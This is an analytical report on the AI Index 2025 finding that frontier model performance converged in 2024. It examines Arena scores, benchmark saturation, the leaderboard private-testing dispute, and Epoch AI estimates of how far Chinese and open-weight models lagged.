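# The AI Index 2025 finding that frontier model performance converged in 2024

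## What the AI Index reported and how it got its numbers

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It compiles data on AI research, investment, regulation, public opinion and system performance. The 2025 edition came out on 7 April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025). One finding was that frontier performance converged during 2024, meaning that the leading AI models lost much of their advantage over the models behind them.

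A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI and Google dominated this group when ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which presents the convergence finding in its second chapter, lists the companies that had joined them since: Meta, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The Index compared publicly available models, so its figures exclude any that developers had not released.

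These companies differ in whether they release their models' weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how a model responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and run or modify it. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, keeps the weights, and users reach the model through the developer's service. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may still withhold the code or the training data. A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported that closed models had a median advantage of 24.2% over open models across ten benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems.

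Most of the new evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 (renamed Arena by 2026). A visitor types in a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess, where only the differences between scores have meaning. The scores reflect which answers people preferred, and these can include wrong answers. The software developer Willison (2025) describes the site as the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation". It had collected about 200,000 votes by early 2024 and more than a million by early 2025.

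### The gaps

The table gives the main figures from Stanford HAI. The percentages are differences in Arena scores as a share of the score. The points are percentage points, the difference between two models' results on the same test.

| Comparison | Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model over tenth | Arena score | 11.9% (early 2024) | 5.4% (early 2025) |
| First model over second | Arena score | 4.9% (2023) | 0.7% (2024) |
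| Best US model over best Chinese | Arena score | 9.26% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
| Best closed model over best open-weight | Arena score | 8.04% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
| Best US model over best Chinese | MMLU | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| Best US model over best Chinese | MMMU | 13.5 points (end of 2023) | 8.1 points (end of 2024) |
| Best US model over best Chinese | MATH | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |
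| Best US model over best Chinese | HumanEval | 31.6 points (end of 2023) | 3.7 points (end of 2024) |
| Best closed model over best open-weight | MMLU | 15.9 points (late 2023) | 0.1 points (end of 2024) |

The four tests in the lower half have fixed questions with known answers, so their scores don't depend on votes. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences. MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions that involve charts, maps, tables or chemical structures, so a model has to interpret images as well as text. MATH has 12,500 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 handwritten programming problems. Chinese models came within four points of the American ones on all of these tests except MMMU, which began with the smallest gap and ended with the largest.

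Stanford HAI took these scores from leaderboards, public repositories, and the companies' own papers and announcements rather than running the tests itself, and it assumed that the companies' reports were accurate. In the same chapter, the AI Index warns that developers sometimes prompt a model in a nonstandard way that raises its score, as Google did when it reported an MMLU result for Gemini Ultra. The MMLU scores that developers publish can differ by up to five percentage points from what academic researchers later measure.

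Gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 points are far smaller than an error of five points, so they show only that the leaders were about level on MMLU at the end of 2024. The evidence for the narrowing itself is stronger, because an error of that size could not account for a gap that fell from 17.5 points to almost nothing.

Stanford HAI describes its benchmark scores as current to mid-February 2025, but a footnote in the same chapter puts the collection in early January. Among the Arena figures, the list of the ten best models is a snapshot from January 2025, while the charts tracking the leading American, Chinese, closed and open-weight models continue into February.

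### One measurement behind two findings

The two figures of 1.70% are the same measurement. On the chart of American and Chinese models, the American line ends at an Arena score of 1,385 and the Chinese line at 1,362. The chart of closed and open-weight models ends at the same two scores. A third chart, which breaks the scores down by company, lists Google at 1,385 and DeepSeek at 1,362. Google's model was American and closed, and DeepSeek's was Chinese and open-weight, so both figures compare the same two models. The difference is 23 points, or 1.69% of DeepSeek's score. The published 1.70% presumably comes from unrounded scores.

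In January 2024 the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 9.26%, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 8.04%. The same OpenAI model was both the best American and the best closed model, so the different gaps presumably mean that the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model were different systems. By February 2025 a single DeepSeek model was both. The Arena results for Chinese and open-weight models catching up are therefore not independent evidence, and an error in DeepSeek's or Google's score would affect both findings.

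The fixed tests also give the open-weight finding some independent support. Stanford HAI attributes open-weight models' rapid improvement on these tests largely to Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, and then to other strong open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of December.

The charts don't include the names of the two models in the Arena comparison. The Google model may be Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model that took the lead on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*. The most likely DeepSeek candidate is R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek's entry in the January top ten was still the older V3, in seventh place. In the leaderboard's separate coding ranking, V3 scored 1,317 against 1,369 for the leading Google model, a gap of 3.8%. Coding is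 only one category of votes, but this gap suggests that a good part of the narrowing to 1.70% came from one release in the last weeks before Stanford HAI stopped collecting data.

### The two top-ten lists

The AI Index compared the first-ranked model with the tenth using two lists a year apart. It apparently used the same lists to compare the first with the second. Stanford HAI printed the earlier list in the 2024 edition and the later one in the 2025 edition.

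| Rank | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | Gemini-Exp-1206 (Google) |
| 2 | GPT-4, March 2023 version (OpenAI) | ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) |
| 3 | GPT-4, June 2023 version (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) |
| 4 | Mistral Medium (Mistral) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) |
| 5 | Claude 1 (Anthropic) | o1 (OpenAI) |
| 6 | Claude 2.0 (Anthropic) | o1-preview (OpenAI) |
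| 7 | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) |
| 8 | Gemini Pro (Google) | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| 9 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | Step-2 (StepFun) |
| 10 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) |

Each list contains four companies, so by this count the top of the leaderboard was no more crowded in 2025 than in 2024. Mistral and Anthropic dropped out, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and StepFun, came in. If anything, the top became more concentrated, since Google and OpenAI held eight of the ten places in January 2025, up from five a year before. The best open-weight model ranked seventh in both lists, Mixtral in 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2025.

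The lists rank individual models, so a company can hold several places with different versions of its product. In January 2024 the first and tenth models both came from OpenAI. The tenth was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the generation before GPT-4, so the 11.9% gap was between OpenAI's newest model and an older, weaker one that it still offered. In January 2025 the first and tenth models both came from Google. The fall from 11.9% to 5.4% shows that the top ten models' scores now fitted into a narrower range, but it is poor evidence of how far one company led another, because each gap was between two models from the same company.

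The figures for the top two models have a similar problem, but in the opposite direction. In the first list, the 4.9% gap was between two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's nearest competitor, Mistral, was in fourth place, so OpenAI led the next company by at least 4.9% and probably more. In the second list, the 0.7% gap was between Google and OpenAI. The gap between the leading company and its closest rival therefore narrowed by at least as much as Stanford HAI reported.

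### The scores by company

For competition between companies the better evidence is the chart with one line for each developer's best model. In February 2025 it ended at these scores:

| Company | Arena score | Points behind Google |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,385 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1,366 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1,362 | 23 |
| xAI | 1,288 | 97 |
| Anthropic | 1,284 | 101 |
| Meta | 1,269 | 116 |
| Mistral | 1,252 | 133 |

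Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were close together at the top. xAI was 74 points behind DeepSeek, more than three times the gap between Google and DeepSeek. xAI and the three companies below it were within 36 points of one another. By Stanford HAI's method, Google led Mistral by 10.6%, slightly less than the 11.9% gap between the first and tenth models a year earlier. Google led OpenAI by 1.4%, twice the 0.7% gap between the top two models on the January list.

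The chart covers a selection of developers, and the size of the drop from third to fourth place depends partly on that selection. It omits StepFun, whose Step-2 scored above 1,300 in January, higher than xAI's score in February. Including StepFun would probably have made the drop smaller. Even so, the chart shows a leading group of three and a looser group some way behind, and "convergence" describes the leading group much better than the whole field.

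### How Stanford HAI and the press read the figures

Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) draws a broader conclusion in its main takeaways, which describe the frontier as "increasingly competitive—and increasingly crowded" and cite the figures for the first and tenth models and for the top two. The chapter adds that high-quality models were now available from a growing number of developers, and says this confirmed a 2023 prediction that AI companies had no "moat" to protect them from rivals. The takeaways are more guarded about China. They say the United States still produced more of the top models (40 notable ones in 2024, against China's 15), but that the differences on major benchmarks had shrunk to "near parity". They also say the gap between closed and open-weight models narrowed from 8% to 1.7% "on some benchmarks", though in the chapter both numbers come from Chatbot Arena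 alone.

Stanford HAI also gave governments a shorter version, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025). It reprinted the Arena charts by company and by openness under a heading that mentioned both "remarkable" jumps in performance and gaps in standardized evaluation. It presented the comparison with China separately, as a sign of intensifying competition. That comparison used the four fixed tests and reported a gap of less than ten percentage points on each. Policymakers who read only this version would not have learned that the Chinese and open-weight results on Arena came from the same model.

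The press mostly repeated the figures as reported and gave most prominence to China. Axios headlined its article *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025), though it opened by calling the United States still the global leader. WIRED's account, which reached security readers through OODA Loop's *The AI Race Has Gotten Crowded* (2025), said that two American companies were at the cutting edge when ChatGPT went viral but that the race was no longer purely American. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* (2025) presented the scores of 1,385 and 1,362 as the United States against China, although they belonged to two companies' models.

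The strongest wording appeared in a *Nature* article, also published by Scientific American as *Where AI Is Now* (2025). It attributed to the Index the claim that the earlier American lead in model quality "has disappeared". That claim fits the 0.3-point gap on MMLU but is too strong given the Index's other figures, since American models still led by 8.1 points on MMMU and held first place on Arena.

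## What a gap in test scores measures

The difference between two Arena scores is an estimate of how often voters would prefer one model's answers to the other's. The site calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that rates competitors from paired contests and allows for the strength of each opponent. A simple count of wins would favor models that mostly met weak opponents. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, switched from Elo to this method in December 2023. The new method gave more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

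### From votes to win rates

The method, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe in full, gives every model a strength. The chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most likely. The Arena score is the logarithm of a model's strength plus a constant, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Leaving ties aside, the expected win rate for a lead of d points is:

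1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of zero points gives an expected win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. The formula also applies to two models that haven't been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A's expected win rate against C is 76%.

Stanford HAI gave most of its gaps as percentages, which must be converted to points before finding the win rates. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reproduces the March 2024 leaderboard, where GPT-4 Turbo, the leader in January, scored 1,251. If that score was 11.9% above the tenth model's, the gap was about 133 points. The ten models on the January 2025 list scored between 1,300 and 1,380, so a 5.4% gap is about 70 points. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses the Index's data, gives the American lead over China in points.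 The other figures in the table are approximate conversions of the published percentages.

| Comparison | Early 2024: lead and win rate | Early 2025: lead and win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First model over tenth | 133 points, 68% | 70 points, 60% |
| First model over second | 58 points, 58% | 10 points, 51% |
| Best US model over best Chinese | 103 points, 64% | 23 points, 53% |
| Best closed model over best open-weight | 90 points, 63% | 23 points, 53% |

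Every gap shrank in both points and percentages. By February 2025, voters would have preferred the leading Google model to DeepSeek's in about 53 out of 100 comparisons.

The gap between the first and tenth models began to narrow early. In the March 2024 snapshot, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the tenth model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, by 105 points. More than 40% of the year's narrowing had therefore happened within about two months, as new models pushed GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the top ten.

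A large difference in ability can produce a modest difference in win rates. GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the previous generation, by 133 points, but under the rating formula the older model's expected win rate is still almost a third. Many people ask a chatbot for things that both models can do, in which case the vote depends on taste. A win rate of 53% therefore doesn't show that the two models were almost equally good at difficult work.

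### Why the percentages mean nothing

The votes determine only the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score changes no win rate, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength by convention and measure the others against it. A gap expressed as a percentage of an Arena score therefore depends on that arbitrary choice.

If the site had set every score 1,000 points lower, Google's model would have scored 385 and DeepSeek's 362. The gap would still be 23 points and the expected win rate still 53%, but the percentage gap would be 6.4% instead of 1.7%. The American lead in January 2024 would have been roughly 90% on that scale instead of 9.26%. The zero of the Celsius scale is also a convention, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

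The percentages also slightly exaggerate the narrowing. The leading Chinese score rose by about 250 points, so Stanford HAI divided the later gap by a larger number. The American lead fell by a factor of 4.5 in points and 5.4 in percentages. This difference is too small to affect the finding that the gaps narrowed.

### What voters reward

The votes record preferences, but they also contain information about quality, since Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the site's voters and expert raters. However, most votes come from short exchanges. In the first 243,000 conversations, up to January 2024, the average prompt was about 95 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. The votes therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can find a fault in a large program or work for hours without supervision.

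The size of a gap also depends on who votes. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) trained two copies of the same small model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 when Claude was. AI judges may favor answers like their own more strongly than human voters would, but changing only the judge moved the gap by 88 points.

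Voters also tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type, and this preference is partly independent of the content. Style control adjusts for this by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation, to estimate how the models would compare if their answers had a similar style. This can change the rankings considerably. Stanford HAI shows the effect on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test that uses 500 difficult prompts from the site and an AI judge. With style control on, OpenAI's o1-mini fell from first place to fourth, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first.

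The original convergence figures appear not to include style control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used scores with style control to give new figures for February 2025. In these, OpenAI's o1 replaced a Google model as the top American model, with 1,405 points to DeepSeek-R1's 1,400. The gap was 5 points instead of 23, which gives o1 an expected win rate of 51%. Stanford HAI exported the new scores in March 2026, so style control may not be the only difference between the two sets.

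Style control seems to have narrowed the gap between DeepSeek and the American leaders, whereas it should have widened the gap if DeepSeek had come close mainly through attractive formatting. Not every DeepSeek model benefited, however. In a June 2025 copy of the leaderboard, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) lists one in third place without style control and sixth with it.

The new series also gives the finding about open-weight models some support that doesn't depend on DeepSeek. With style control on, the best open-weight model in August 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was only 7 points behind the best closed one. By this measure, an American open-weight model had almost closed the gap months before DeepSeek did.

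### How much of a small gap is noise

Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it is only known to within a range, called the confidence interval. The models near the top of Cherry AI's June 2025 copy had between 12,000 and 24,000 votes each, and their intervals were about 5 points either way. Stanford HAI gave no intervals for its two February scores. If those intervals were also about 5 points either way, the 23-point gap had a margin of about 7 points, and Google's expected win rate was between 52% and 54%. R1 was new in February and probably had a wider interval. But even if both scores were uncertain by 10 points, the margin on the gap would be about 14 points, so Google's lead was probably not due to chance.

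The restated gap of 5 points could easily be noise, so the votes don't show whether o1 or R1 was ahead. The leaderboard's ranking rule allows for such cases. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Three models shared first place in March 2024, with scores of 1,253, 1,251 and 1,248.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

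Confidence intervals account for chance in which votes came in, but not for unequal treatment of the models, which is the subject of the most detailed criticism of the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They had a stake in the matter because several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own open-weight models. They began the study after one of those models seemed to get too few votes.

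Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. Developers could put several anonymous versions of a model on the site and release only the one that scored best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, which they identified by asking the models who had made them. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several is on average too high, even if all the versions are equally good. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points for twenty versions, so the size of the effect is unclear.

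"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the live Chatbot Arena site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be noise, and the intervals of about 20 points either way are wide enough to explain it. The 38-point gap between the different versions may be partly real.

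The other complaint was about unequal access to data. Every time a model appears on the site, its developer can collect the user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, they trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data beat a Llama model in 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the version with 70% Arena data in its training mix won 49.9%. Its MMLU score didn't improve, which suggests that it had learned what Arena users ask and like rather than become more capable in general.

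The site's operators, by then called LMArena, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They argued that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrived. They said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. They also pointed out that Arena-Hard-Auto uses an AI judge and is not the leaderboard. They promised to state the testing rules more clearly and to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had come in.

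LMArena and the researchers had similar figures for open models' share of the data. LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused the researchers of putting it at 8.8%. But the researchers' paper gave 8.9%, and only for fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

They disagreed more deeply about what counts as an improvement. LMArena's figure of 11 points includes only the gain from luck when a developer picks the best of several scores. If a developer tests genuinely different versions and picks the one voters like best, LMArena regards the extra points as earned. That is reasonable for a measure of preference, but the chosen version may be no better at anything else.

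Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case. In April 2025 its Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. It had been "optimized for conversationality", as quoted in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version to the site. According to Stanford HAI, Meta also faced accusations of training on test questions and disputed the criticism.

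Willison thought LMArena's first reply to Singh and colleagues missed the point, because letting companies hide their worse scores encourages them to game the site. LMArena's longer reply addresses this, though its 11-point estimate comes from LMArena's own analysis.

### Which way the biases push

Llama 4 came out after Stanford HAI had collected its data, so the dispute over it doesn't directly affect the convergence figures, but private testing and unequal access to data might. Both mostly favored large American companies with closed models, and would have made Google's lead over DeepSeek look larger than it was. If private testing had raised Google's score by LMArena's figure of 11 points, and DeepSeek's by nothing, the true gap would have been 12 points instead of 23. If the gain had been close to the simulated 50 or 100 points, DeepSeek would have been ahead. These biases therefore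 give no reason to doubt that the Chinese or open-weight models' progress was real, and if the biases grew during 2024, they hid some of that progress.

The gap between first and tenth is more easily distorted, because a company that enters many similar models can fill much of the top ten with them, as Google and OpenAI did in January 2025. The scores then bunch together without any rival catching up. Singh and colleagues report that an experimental Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o took it on November 20, and another Gemini model took it back the next day. They infer that Google was probably testing several versions at once. Frequent releases like these may explain some of the fall from 133 points to 70.

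Easy questions could make the models appear to converge in all three comparisons. If the leading models answer most prompts well, voters see less difference between the answers and the win rates move toward 50%, even if one model is much better at hard tasks. But the share of prompts about mathematics and coding was rising, and these are more likely to reveal differences between strong models. The votes alone can't show which effect was larger.

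### Tests near their ceiling

Tests with fixed answers have a stricter version of the same problem. They become saturated when the top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The best score on MMLU rose only about six points in a year and a half, from GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023 to 92.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The human baseline is 89.8%. Critics cited by Stanford HAI also say that some of the questions are faulty, which would put the practical ceiling below 100%. With so little room for the leader to improve, almost any progress by the other models would narrow the gap.

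A small gap near the top of the scale can still matter. A model that scores 95% makes two and a half times as many errors as one that scores 98%. If the questions models still miss are the hard ones, those three points may represent much more ability than three points in the middle of the scale, but they may mean nothing if the questions are faulty.

Stanford HAI took companies' reported results as accurate, which adds to the uncertainty. Developers may also have trained their models on the test questions, often by accident, because the questions are on the internet. This contamination pushes scores toward the maximum. It would create a false convergence if the trailing models' training data contained more of the questions than the leading models' did, but the Index's comparison doesn't test for that.

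Harder tests give a better idea of what saturation might have hidden, and their results are mixed. MMLU-Pro removes trivial and faulty questions from MMLU, adds harder ones and offers more answer choices per question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score that Stanford HAI recorded on it, 84.0%, ahead of o1-mini at 80.3%, though the published comparison omitted the full version of o1. On MMMU, which includes images, the best model scored 78.2%, leaving room to improve, and the American lead was at its widest. The near-tie on MMLU therefore doesn't extend to every ability, since Chinese models were still clearly behind at interpreting images even though DeepSeek was strong on difficult text questions.

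## How far behind the followers were in months

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. A time lag is the number of months between a leader reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. The score gap can shrink while the time lag stays the same. Suppose a follower reaches every level six months after the leader. If the leader gains 20 points a year on a test, the follower is 10 points behind. If the leader's progress then slows to 4 points a year because the test is nearly saturated, the gap falls to 2 points, but the follower is still six months behind.

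A gap in scores can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, the frontier advanced by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterward. A seven-month lag therefore equaled about 3.5 points at the old pace and about 8 at the new one.

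Most published lags are based on when the leader reached the level of the follower's best model. The time the follower will need to match today's leader has to be forecast, and it can be quite different.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. Every model gets one number for its capability, C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

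1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as they share enough tests to link them.

This helps with saturation. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, models at 140 and 145 would score 50% and 73%, while models at 160 and 165 would score 98% and 99%. Both pairs are five points apart in capability, but a harder test is needed to see the gap in the second pair.

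As with Arena scores, only differences between scores on Epoch AI's index have meaning. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. When the index was launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The index excludes Elo-style ratings, so it can be used to check the convergence finding without relying on voters. It still has the other problems of benchmarks, such as developers training their models to do well on particular tests.

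These are the leaders' scores at four dates, from Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026:

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2024 | GPT-4, 126.19 | Yi-34B, 117.04 | 9.2 |
| Mid-February 2025 | o1, 142.67 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.72 | 3.0 |
| Mid-March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | Kimi K2.5, 148.22 | 10.3 |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | Kimi K3, 157.33 | 5.2 |

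The first gap is rough because the error range for Yi-34B is about ten points wide. Even so, the ECI supports the AI Index's finding that Chinese models came much closer during 2024. It also shows that by March 2026 the gap was at least as large as it had been at the start of 2024.

Epoch AI estimates the lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the lag since 2023 averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached the level of GPT-4. The 4-month lag was probably that of DeepSeek-R1, which came out 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. If so, the lag and the score gap both shrank between May 2024 and January 2025.

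### Open models and closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed ones since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points. The lag disappeared in 2024 when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drew level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it returned when o1-mini came out. Open models did better than Chinese models in this period partly because Meta and Mistral were often ahead of the Chinese developers.

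By May 2026 the estimated gap was four months and 8 points. If the rule of thumb about task length still held, 8 points would mean the closed models could complete tasks about three times as long.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were losing ground. Four months was inside the earlier confidence interval, and the new estimate covered only January to May 2026. The two estimates also used different rules for catching up. In the later analysis, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each sample. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, and more so when the scores are noisier. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the estimated lag was six months.

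The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

### Two accounts of the winter of 2024–25

The AI Index collected its data in the winter of 2024–25, and estimates of the lag at that time differ widely. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were closest to closed ones around the release of DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the widest lag on record, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3, released 25 days before R1.

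This is partly because R1, a reasoning model, scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI than V3, which was not a reasoning model. Open models could therefore have been far behind in December and close in January.

V3's own lag also depends on the measure. yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and found that the first closed model to score at least as high as V3 was Claude 3 Opus, released almost ten months earlier, in early 2024. On the ECI, V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat V3 were o1-mini and o1-preview, released only three and a half months before it.

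The choice of tests is probably the main reason. The version of the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used applies hard tests from 2026 to models of every age. Early models score near the bottom, where a tiny difference can change which closed model counts as the first to reach the same score, and so add months to the lag. yaroslavvb warns that the order of the 2023 models is noisy for this reason, and the problem may extend to early 2024. The ECI includes older and easier tests, which separate those models better.

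The analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the lag differently. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long an open model took to cross each one after the first closed model had. They dated each lag to the open model's release and smoothed the results over time. This smoothing can hardly separate two releases 25 days apart, so any peak in the lag at V3 would be averaged into the low point around R1.

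The same analysts found that the lag had grown since R1, to four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The lag may be longer on private benchmarks because developers of open models train on public test questions or tune their models to public tests. Faulty hosting may also lower open models' scores on private benchmarks, since testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret. The lag was smallest around R1 on both kinds of benchmark, which suggests that training for public tests was not the only reason open models caught up before February 2025.

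On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, the lag had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that tests of AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. The index may be a fair measure of everyday usefulness, but it is narrower than the ECI.

### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own evaluations of Chinese models. It found that several DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

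CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model reportedly scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The test's organizers measured about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, so the setup can change scores by several points, but not enough to explain V4 Pro's deficit.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, so there is reason for some caution about its findings. Its broad conclusion that Chinese models were behind matches Epoch AI's.

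### The missing o3

The AI Index covered only released models, so it left out o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024, but didn't release until April 16, 2025. Including o3, which scores 147.06 on the ECI, would have raised the American lead over DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 from 3 points to more than 7.

When a Chinese model matched o3 depends on what counts as a match. The dates and scores behind this table come from Epoch AI:

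| Rule for a match | First Chinese model | Date | Months after o3's release | Months after o3's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranges overlap | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Score within one point | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Higher score | Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 9.4 | 13.2 |

The overlap rule is very lenient, since it counts Qwen as matching o3 despite a score more than two points lower. But the rule requiring a higher score isn't decisive, because the error ranges of Kimi K2.5 and o3 also overlap. The choice of rule changes the lag by about six months, more than the four months between announcement and release.

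Counting the lag from o3's announcement in December assumes that OpenAI already had a model as good as the one it later released. The two versions may have differed. Stanford HAI cites an April 2025 news report that o3 scored lower on a benchmark than OpenAI had first implied. If the announced version was stronger, Chinese developers may have needed even longer to match it. If OpenAI was still improving the model after December, the release date is the fairer starting point. Chinese developers also have models before they release them, so measuring from o3's announcement to their releases exaggerates the lag.

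### The three gaps in March 2026

A year later, the leading companies were closer together on Arena, but the other two gaps had widened. In March 2026, Stanford HAI found Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) within 25 points of each other. The top four had spanned 97 points in the previous edition, but those scores apparently lacked style control, so the comparison is loose. The lead also changed hands more often than before. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

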